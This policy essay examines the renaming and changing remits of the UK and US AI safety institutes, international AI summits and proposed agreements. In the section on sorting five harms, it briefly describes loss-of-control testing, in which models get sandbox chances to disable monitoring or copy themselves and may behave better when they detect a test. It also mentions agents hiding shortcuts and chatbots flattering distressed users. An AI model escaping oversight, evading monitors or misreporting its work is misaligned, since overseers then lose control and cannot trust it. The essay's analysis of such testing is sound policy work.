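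Research on persuasion is the best test of what the new name changed, because a chatbot that shifts political opinions is hard to classify as a weapons or crime risk. In December 2025 researchers from the AI Security Institute and several universities published a study in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade made it considerably more persuasive but less accurate. The institute still featured the study on its home page in autumn 2026, beside a comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers.

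This work survived because the 2023 plan, which mentioned bias only once, listed persuasion twice, as a tool for attackers and as an effect on society. Researchers could therefore continue studying persuasion under the first heading after ministers lost interest in the second. The institute also surveyed how many people in Britain turn to AI for emotional support or company, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the figure at about a third. According to Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, the institute justified its wider interests by arguing that people will adopt AI safely only if the government deals with the security risks and earns their trust.

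When the government changed the institute's name, it dropped bias from the institute's remit and added criminal misuse. Critics thought the loss important. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut out bias and had made nobody responsible for the effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Lloyd answered for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them, under data protection, competition and equality law. This answer is reasonable for a hiring product but less convincing for a general-purpose model that thousands of employers may build into their own software, because the institute sees such a model before its release and regulators normally do not.

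The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) raised a different worry. The renamed institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and AI Now feared that the government was turning towards military use of advanced AI, with the security weaknesses that such systems bring. This is a familiar risk of securitisation, because a body that seeks attention in the name of security may get it mainly from the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which also buy the technology it tests.

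The institute kept its funding after its name changed. In 2023 the government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it was still needed. According to ABC News, the institute's budget is now about eight times the American centre's $10 million. By 2025 it employed more than a hundred technical staff, an unusually large number for a body with no legal powers.

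The AI Security Institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 Burnham broke up the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Responsibility for online safety and disinformation went to the culture department, which separates the institute from two of its original interests. In September Burnham's ministers made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and the security adviser to the government's new AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's current mission statement on the government's website uses the word "security" only in the institute's name. The AI minister seems comfortable with the language of both safety and security, judging by the title of Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure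 Britain in the age of AI*.

### America: three names in three years

The Commerce Department put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has little experience of enforcing rules. The institute's original tasks in 2023 were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for new risks and address known ones. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their main models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, like the British ones.

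In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He also changed the institute's tasks more than Peter Kyle had changed those of its British counterpart.

| Subject | Before June 2025 | After June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
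| Risks | Emerging risks and known impacts, without a fixed list | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI | No separate task | Compare American and rival systems, and look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in the rivals' |
| Companies | Voluntary testing and guidelines | The same, and serve as industry's main contact in government |
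| Other countries | Cooperate on safety testing | Guard against foreign rules that burden American companies |

The word "demonstrable" affects scope the most. Officials can demonstrate that a model answers questions about nerve agents. They have more difficulty demonstrating that people might one day lose control of such a model, so a strict reader could exclude that risk.

The centre's early work under its new name followed the new list. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that they were weaker than American models, easier to hijack, and repeated the Chinese Communist Party's misleading narratives more often. Kyle had told the British institute not to work on freedom of speech, but Lutnick's centre was now measuring the political content of chatbots' answers, though only for foreign chatbots.

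In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the hurry to rewrite documents and digital systems at NASA, and *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its powers and the risks it covers did not change.

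The centre's problems in 2026 have had little to do with its name. Congress gave it about $10 million in 2024, when it was still a safety institute, and ABC News reports that its yearly funding is the same now. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and dismissed him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular models. By then OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

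The centre still does some public work. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, published a benchmark it had made with the centre for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The following month officials asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much an AI system adds to what people can do. Both fit a security mandate closely. But the guide does not replace test results for a named model, which Congress had asked about.

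The White House has also brought the centre closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials will move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. Critics fear that politicians will soften or hide findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring influence and funds. The same hopes and fears apply to the British institute in the Cabinet Office, though it has far more staff and its directors' letter to the prime minister is public.

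It is still unclear how much of the government's testing runs through the centre, and Reuters states only that the centre "plays a role". An executive order asked companies to show powerful new models to the government before releasing them (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials completed the detailed framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the public had not seen it. Because the framework is voluntary, it gives the centre no power to stop a release.

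The government found that power in trade law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The centre is part of the department, but changing the centre's mandate would not have affected this authority.

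Two senators from opposite parties, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, asked the White House that October to give the centre the budget and expertise to keep up with the models it tests. They also called for independent tests for "serious national security risks", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They did not ask for bias or jobs to return to the centre's remit. The narrow agenda has support in both parties, which the broad one lacks, but so far this has not brought the centre more money.

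### What should "AI safety" mean?

Both governments could rename their institutes so easily partly because people who work on AI safety had never agreed on what the term covers. In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest definition, which they call the Safety Conception. It counts a research project as AI safety if, and only if, the project aims to prevent or reduce harm that AI systems cause. The British government's 2023 definition is close to this.

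Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that many researchers use "AI safety" more narrowly. Some describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and some treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. The two philosophers ask which concept would be best to have, and give two reasons for their broader one. It shows that work on bias, privacy and misinformation is continuous with work on the risks that the field has treated as central. It also makes people judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits, without ruling some out in advance.

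Three ordinary failures show why the first reason is strong. A hiring program learns the prejudices in past decisions because its developers trained it to match those decisions. A chatbot trained to please its users may agree with someone who is thinking of suicide. An agent trained to finish tasks may hide the shortcuts it took. In each case, the developers rewarded the system for something that only resembled what they wanted, so understanding one of these failures teaches a researcher something about the others.

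The usual objection to a broad definition of AI safety is the one Roland Paris made to human security, that a term covering every harm does not help anyone choose between them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can answer that a definition only has to determine which projects belong to the field, and that projects can then be ranked on their merits. This works for a research field, where thousands of people and many funders make their own choices. It is less help to the head of an institute with a fixed budget, who has to turn away good projects, explain the decision to a minister, and so needs a way to choose among projects that all have merit.

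One good argument for limiting AI safety to catastrophic risk is that others neglect it. A catastrophe may be impossible to undo, and a company that caused one would bear only a small part of the loss, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Lawyers, journalists and regulators already pursue discriminatory or careless products. The British government said in 2023 that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A public institute therefore cannot leave these tests to universities.

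This is a good reason for an institute to put catastrophes first, but a weaker reason to define the word by them. There is no agreement on how bad or how likely an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Small harms also add up when more than a billion people use AI. And because catastrophes are rare, the evidence about them has to come largely from lesser failures. Researchers learned more about loss of control from the attack on Hugging Face, which was not a catastrophe, than they could have from a forecast.

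A third group reserves "safety" for harm that nobody meant to cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, dealt with accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design. The best argument for this limit is that accidents and misuse need different remedies. Engineers can prevent accidents by designing better systems, but criminals will try to get around those improvements, so dealing with misuse also takes police work, intelligence and control over who gets access.

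A single AI incident often involves both misuse and accident. If someone tricks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, the person is malicious, but the model has also failed to do what its developers designed it to do. The Hugging Face attack looked like a crime, but there seems to have been no criminal. A body that dealt only with accidents could therefore have taken the case, while one that dealt only with misuse could not, although the victim's losses were the same either way. The "freedom from fear" definition of human security has a similar difficulty with famine, which it covers only if somebody intended the deaths.

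The engineers' strict sense of "safety" and Kyle's of "security" each leave out about half of what the British institute does, so the institute has been right not to take its name strictly. The choice of word still matters in politics. Lutnick's remarks show that some American conservatives see "safety" as a cover for censorship, and AI Now's statement shows that some campaigners think "security" invites military involvement.

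### Five harms, sorted three ways

Suppose a company plans to release a general-purpose model, and people have raised five worries about it. It might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Its developers might lose control of it. It might encourage a user to self-harm. It might favour men when employers use it to screen job applicants. And it might do office work so well that firms dismiss their clerks.

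An institute could have any of three mandates. A broad mandate covers all harm from AI, as the British institute's did in 2023. A security-only mandate covers crime and threats to national security, as Kyle described them. A threshold mandate covers harm from any cause, if it is severe enough to endanger the core of human life.

| Harm | Broad | Security-only | Threshold | What the testers would do |
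|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a pathogen | Covered | Covered | Covered | Compare novices who have the model's help with novices who do not |
| Loss of control | Covered | Unclear, since there may be no enemy | Covered, if a small chance of disaster counts | Give the model chances to escape or cheat in a sandbox |
| Encouraging self-harm | Covered | Left out | Covered, unless the harm must also be widespread | Simulate long conversations with distressed users |
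| Biased hiring | Covered | Left out | Usually left out | Submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex |
| Job losses | Covered | Left out | Covered only if many people lose their livelihoods | Study employers and wages, since no test of the model alone is enough |

All three mandates cover the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen. To test for this, an institute's staff could recruit volunteers with no laboratory training and let half of them use the model while the rest had only the internet. Both groups would plan a series of harmless steps that stand in for the dangerous ones. Biologists would then grade the plans without knowing who had used the model, and the difference between the two groups' scores would be the model's uplift. The test depends on choosing the right steps, and the people who know which steps defeat most would-be attackers tend to work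 for governments, which is why governments want their own institutes.

Loss of control fits badly under the security-only mandate if officials take the mandate to cover only threats from enemies. To test for it, staff would give the model a task in a sandbox and an opportunity to escape control, such as a way to switch off the monitoring or copy itself to another computer. They would repeat the test many times, because even a rare failure could be disastrous in a system that millions of people use. They would also have to check whether the model had detected the test, since it might behave better there than elsewhere.

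The threshold mandate seems to combine the advantages of the other two, but it does not rank the harms that meet it. In an invented example, the model adds a chance of one in 10,000 a year of a pandemic that would kill ten million people, and its conversations contribute to 300 suicides a year. The pandemic is the greater danger, with 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the chance is really one in 100,000, the expected deaths fall to 100 and the suicides are the greater danger. Nobody can yet estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so the director would still have to decide on other grounds.

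Testing the chatbot before release also has limits. A model that answers one alarming message well may still, over several weeks, come to agree with everything a lonely user says. Testers can simulate long conversations, but the best evidence comes from the company's records after launch. In 2023, the British government expected the institute to use such data and incident reports for some of its work on AI's effects on society. A mandate limited to security gives its staff little reason to request this information.

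Biased hiring is the easiest of the five harms to test. A small team could feed the model thousands of pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, and count how often the man's gets the higher score. The British test of career advice worked in much the same way. Only the broad mandate clearly calls for such a test. An institute that leaves it out saves very little money but avoids a political argument, since people who agree that nobody should build a nerve agent disagree sharply about what counts as bias.

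Job losses show the weakness of the broad mandate. If clerks lost their jobs because a model worked as intended, testers would have no fault to find. They could measure which office tasks the model performs well, but whether a firm then dismisses anyone depends on wages, contracts and demand for its services, which labour economists understand better than software testers do. The 2023 definition included economic harm, but none of the institute's four areas for early testing dealt with employment.

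An institute with a security-only mandate would leave biased hiring, online harms and job losses to other bodies. British ministers can point to equality law for hiring and to the culture department for online safety, and a finance or labour ministry can monitor employment. Unlike the institute, these bodies can enforce rules or change policy. But they usually have no access to a model before its release, and may first learn that it is biased from a rejected job applicant.

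## International AI bodies and the scope of what they may discuss

The British government opened its AI safety institute during the first international AI safety summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park. Choosing which harms to cover is harder for governments at such meetings than for the head of a national institute, who can leave biased hiring software to the regulator that enforces equality law. No international regulator has that power over a foreign software company, so governments may never jointly address a harm they leave off their agenda. But each subject they add gives some of them a new reason not to sign an agreement.

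### Four summits and a widening agenda

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union described a broad range of concerns but planned joint work on a much narrower set. They noted that people already encountered AI in housing, employment, education and the courts, and they called issues such as bias, privacy and human rights "critically important". Their joint work concerned "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, along with some specialised systems that could be equally harmful. The signatories feared "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. That wording covers loss of control as well as misuse.

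The signatories took on few duties, so China and the United States could both sign without changing what they were doing. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home, while accepting that their approaches might differ. They encouraged companies to be open about dangerous capabilities but did not require it.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists ten countries, the EU and the main Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It does not list China. From the start, far more governments were willing to describe the risks together than to cooperate on testing for them.

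At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI from China, agreed to publish frameworks stating what level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company would set its own level. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work towards shared thresholds, but China did not sign their statement. Leaders at the summit also added innovation and inclusion to safety as aims of their cooperation.

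France left safety out of the name of its February 2025 summit, the AI Action Summit, and the main statement dealt with access to AI, jobs, market concentration and the environment. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned there that the power of AI rests "in the hands of a few" (UN Geneva, 2025). The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, and the United States did not sign the statement. Britain also refused, objecting that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security, and three days later it renamed its AI safety institute.

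India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The declaration's seven pillars, which the Indian government called "chakras", cover subjects such as skills, wider access, energy efficiency and trustworthy systems. Safety had been the whole programme at Bletchley, but in New Delhi it shared a single pillar with other subjects.

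| Summit | Who signed | Main subjects | What they took on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Severe risks from the most advanced AI | To study the risks together and make policy at home |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU; 16 companies | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Companies: to publish limits and keep to them. Ministers: to work towards shared thresholds |
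| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | Access, jobs, competition, the environment | General priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations within a week, including the United States, China and Russia | Growth, skills, access, science, trust | Voluntary principles |

The figure for New Delhi comes from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and NewsX reports the American, Chinese and Russian signatures. The list published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, also includes Iran, Myanmar and Switzerland, which rarely sign the same text on contentious subjects. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary, which made the declaration easy to sign. Like the General Assembly's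 2012 text on human security, the declaration covers many subjects and creates no obligations.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but a broad agenda was not enough to attract everyone. The Paris statement of 2025 also covered many subjects and asked for very little, yet two of the most important governments in the field rejected it. The two agendas probably appealed to different people. India's put economic growth near the front, while France's gave more space to the environment and market power, which the new American administration disliked. Governments evidently consider which subjects an agenda covers as well as how many.

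### The institutes that test together

The governments that had met separately at Bletchley to discuss testing signed a statement of intent in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety. In November 2024, most of them launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They gave the network four tasks: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and helping countries at every level of development to take part. Members made no binding commitments to one another, and the network has no power over companies.

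The members' joint tests have covered modest subjects but have taught useful lessons about testing methods. In the first, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the result. Without that work, two governments could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Later rounds, in 2025, compared models' safeguards in about ten languages, and then tested AI agents for leaks of private information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

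Some work, such as testing models in many languages, fits both a narrow and a broad security agenda. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language, a criminal can translate the request, so the gap is a security problem. Speakers of that language also get a less safe product, which matters to their government even if no criminal is involved.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American governments had already taken "safety" out of their own institutes' names. Britain had replaced it with "security", which is also a goal, but the network's new name refers only to methods. This is convenient for a group whose members disagree about which harms matter. A British institute that no longer works on bias and an American centre that looks for "demonstrable"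 risks can agree on how to measure a model's abilities. But because the name doesn't state the purpose of the measurements, members have to settle it each time they choose a test.

### What the experts may write about

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned an assessment of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty countries nominate advisers. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. This excludes much of the software that already affects people, such as programs built only to score loan applications.

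The scope of the International AI Safety Report depends on which harms it covers as well as which technology. The first full edition, in January 2025, had sections on biological weapons and loss of control, but also on bias, jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second edition, in February 2026, concentrated on risks from the most advanced AI capabilities. It kept a section on jobs and added one on human autonomy, but no longer had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment. The report therefore became narrower at about the same time as the summits became broader. One advantage of the report is that governments do not need to agree on its conclusions, only to accept that experts should draw them.

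In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a second group of experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution limits both to the non-military uses of AI, but their remits are otherwise broad. The panel is to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to report in a way that helps policymakers without telling them what to do. The Dialogue's subjects include safety, human rights, gaps in skills and computing power, the effects on languages and cultures, and openly available models.

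This exclusion made the resolution easier to agree on, because military powers do not want the Assembly supervising their weapons, but it leaves out some of the deadliest uses of AI. It is also hard to apply, because the same model can summarise hospital records and help choose targets. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also warned about AI in targeting and in the control of nuclear weapons, and again asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed such weapons for years under the UN convention whose consensus rule blocked a landmine ban in 1996. In 2012 several governments feared that human security would move subjects from the Assembly to the Council, whereas with AI, states kept military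 uses out of the Assembly's new bodies from the beginning.

The panel has forty members, whom Guterres proposed and the Assembly appointed in February 2026. UN India quotes him as saying that its membership shows that "AI must belong to everyone". The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, the only countries to do so. The United States objected to the UN doing this work at all.

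Since then the panel has written about both severe and everyday problems. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, whether or not anyone misused it, as UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* records. In November it published a brief on helping countries develop their own AI capabilities, which recommended that they test systems in their own languages. The warning about catastrophe also appears in the Bengio report, but a body limited to frontier AI would probably not have published a separate paper on helping countries develop their capabilities.

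The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres opened it by complaining that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The strongest evidence for the Dialogue's value is Guterres's figure, in a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Its weakness is that governments do not negotiate a text there, so a delegation can leave with no new duties. Rebecca Finlay, who helped to lead the Dialogue's discussion of safe and secure AI, wrote in September that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already existed (*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, 2026). If so, governments still need to commit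 to following it.

### Three proposals in one month

In November 2026 three leaders tried to get such a commitment. President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and companies on 9 November to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Guterres asked for a global framework two weeks later, and on 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact".

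| | Paris Call | UN framework | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to be protected | "Citizens, businesses and institutions" | People in every country, with extra help for poorer ones | The public, and humans as a species that should stay in control |
| Threats | Dangerous misuse, especially cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction; loss of control | Risks from AI in general, especially advanced models | Loss of control, and use by "bad actors" |
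| Means | Common tests, published results, incident alerts, ways to shut models down | Shared safeguards, testing, transparency, independent oversight | Disclosure, incident reports, independent checks, common standards |
| Duties | Signatories' own promises, without dates | None yet | None yet |

The Paris Call is the only one of the three with a finished text and signatures. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to build a common framework for testing the most advanced models and managing their risks, but say little about jobs or bias. The text is therefore closer in scope to Bletchley than to New Delhi, although the signatories also want AI to be "widely available to all".

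The promises vary in strength, as their wording shows. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training. They only "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove safeguards from openly available models, and "recognize the importance" of good internal governance. They will support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments commit to offering safe channels for whistleblowers, but only "recognize the need" to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.

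A few of these promises are specific enough for an outsider to check. The signatories agreed to publish their test findings in a standard format and promised a shared repository, but they set no date for either. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that they also set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak. Ministers had said in Seoul, two and a half years earlier, that they would work towards shared thresholds.

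The governments published slightly different versions of the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. The difference has little practical effect, because the Dutch text does not explain how one signatory could verify that another was keeping its promises.

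The list of signatories has grown quickly. Six countries signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch government's list also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies, according to allAfrica. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Macron wants agreement with the Call's principles to become a condition for market access. That would give the text force, but France could hardly impose this condition alone because it shares a single market with the rest of the EU.

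Guterres proposed the framework at the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that the UN and the Barbadian government organised. He wants shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country apply them. He asked governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already limited expectations. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), but something countries could use to build their own safety systems.

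The organisers of the Bridgetown summit kept military uses off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome. Participants instead called for more investment in AI skills and infrastructure in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to write the framework.

Burnham's plan is the most tightly focused in its main idea, which is that humans must always keep control of AI. He was responding to the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves with little or no human involvement. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he calls for agreement on four "guardrails":

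- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

The last of these goes well beyond human control. Officials could write a test for whether people can shut a system down, but they would struggle to write one for whether AI is a force for good. Burnham may have included it because governments that mainly want AI's benefits would be reluctant to accept a compact that offered only restrictions. If so, he has begun to broaden the agenda before negotiations start.

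### What poorer countries want on the agenda

The argument for a broad agenda starts from differences between countries. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Many governments cannot test a model built elsewhere. AI models also perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A discussion confined to frontier models would mostly concern companies in two countries, and ministers from countries without such companies could reasonably ask why they should attend.

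At Bridgetown, participants proposed that governments, businesses and charities pool computer chips by region so that every country has at least a basic level of computing power. Guterres has also proposed a global fund to help countries develop their own AI capacity. Both measures would help governments check the models they import and give them a reason to cooperate on safety rules that mostly bind others, though neither would make a frontier model safer.

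Guterres adds an argument about legitimacy. At Bletchley in 2023 he wanted global oversight to rest on the UN Charter and human rights (UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight*). In Shanghai in July 2026 he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern a technology that would shape everyone's future (UN News' *Guterres*, 2026). He thinks the UN should lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world.

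This is a good argument for inviting every country, but it does not show that they must discuss every subject. Governments could open a narrow discussion to all countries or hold a broad one among a few rich states. People often confuse broad membership with a broad agenda because the meetings with the most countries have also had the longest agendas. A small state might benefit more from a short text on shutting down dangerous models, if it helped write it, than from a long one that promised it nothing definite.

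The smaller countries' requests are also closer to the narrow agenda than the usual contrast implies. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed at Bridgetown that a frontier company should be liable when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank's computers. She also thought her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, which is a buyer's demand about loss of control. Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Norway and Finland launched a call for such control that 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call almost immediately.

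Poorer countries may therefore accept a narrow list of threats if the means and duties suit them. A kill switch that only the developer can use protects Barbados less than one that Barbados controls. Liability rules that do not apply across borders would also leave the hacked bank with no one to sue. The Paris Call mentions cross-border harm when it discusses liability, but only as something that legal frameworks ought to clarify.

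### Can rivals agree on one risk?

The main argument for a narrow agenda is that governments can turn it into commitments they can check. They can check a commitment to report within three days any case in which a model escaped its sandbox, at least once they have defined an escape, but they have no agreed test for whether the benefits of AI are shared fairly. A narrow text also gives opponents fewer provisions to object to and officials fewer to trade away.

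Supporters of this approach usually have the United States and China in mind. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to lead on preventing loss of control, but needs the support of both countries. Loss of control seems the most promising subject for them, since neither government would gain from a system that nobody could stop. The two governments could discuss it without first settling their disagreements over free speech, open models or the uses of AI in policing. Both accepted in the Bletchley declaration that "unintended issues of control" were a serious risk.

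However, the signatures only partly support this argument. The United States and China both joined the New Delhi declaration, which was broad and voluntary, and neither has joined the Paris Call, which is narrower and more demanding. Both also signed at Bletchley, where the programme was narrow but the duties were slight. What a text requires seems to matter more to them than its breadth. There are too few cases to be sure, and the host, the American president and the time officials had to negotiate also varied.

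A narrow subject makes a commitment easier to write down, but compliance would still be hard to check. If the two countries promised that humans would approve every step by which an AI system improves its successor, each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they cannot see from outside what its computers are doing. They would need access to the laboratories, which would reveal trade secrets and possibly military ones. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is similarly difficult, because the most useful test questions are dangerous to share.

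Burnham's plan will face these problems soon. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article that relays reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. The United States, China and India all belong to the G20, but it works by consensus, so any of them could block the compact or weaken it until it resembled the New Delhi declaration. Burnham could instead take it to willing governments, as Macron did with the Paris Call, and might get stronger wording but fewer of the countries that matter most.

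Choosing the G20 also leaves out Barbados and most of the 111 countries that first discussed AI in Geneva. Burnham has offered to open the British institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The offer of help with testing may be more useful than the compact to a government that has no testers and no seat in the G20.

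## Why some concepts lasted and others faded

Governments have signed broad texts on AI that require nothing, while the United States and China have stayed out of a narrower text with firmer promises. This pattern can be tested over a longer period with the older security concepts. Several are more than twenty years old and have outlasted the ministers who first promoted them, so the scope of each concept can be compared with how it fared.

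### Six cases compared

The comparison includes the cases from the UN, Canada and the two treaties, along with a human security doctrine that a group of advisers proposed to the European Union (EU) in 2004. The first four rows describe scope, and the other six list signs of whether a concept lasted or faded.

| | Human security at the UN | Canada's freedom from fear policy | Landmine ban | International Criminal Court | R2P | EU doctrine |
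|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Everyone | People facing violence or repression | Anyone near a mine | Victims of mass crimes | Populations everywhere | People in crises abroad |
| Threats | Poverty, disease, violence and more | Violence | One weapon | Genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, aggression | The four crimes | Any severe threat |
| Means | Aid, with consent | Diplomacy, sometimes force | Destruction and clearance | Trials | Anything from advice to force | Soldiers and civilians together |
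| Duties on states | None | None | Strict, with deadlines | Strict | Political promises | None |
| Agreed text | 2012 resolution | 1998 declaration with Norway | Treaty | Treaty | 2005 summit text | Mentions in EU strategies |
| Legal duties | None | None | 162 members | 125 members | None new | None |
| Money | Voluntary, mostly Japan's | Canada's own budget | Mostly voluntary | Compulsory contributions | Little | None of its own |
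| Staff | A small unit | A ministry programme | A small support unit | Hundreds | A small shared office | None |
| Use in decisions | Choosing grants | Choosing causes | Destroying stockpiles, clearing land | Warrants and trials | Libya in 2011, mostly routine wording since | Some influence on missions |
| After the sponsor | Untested, since Japan still pays | Dropped after 2006 | Five members left from 2025 | Under American sanctions | Still debated, rarely a basis for coercion | Gone from strategy by 2025 |

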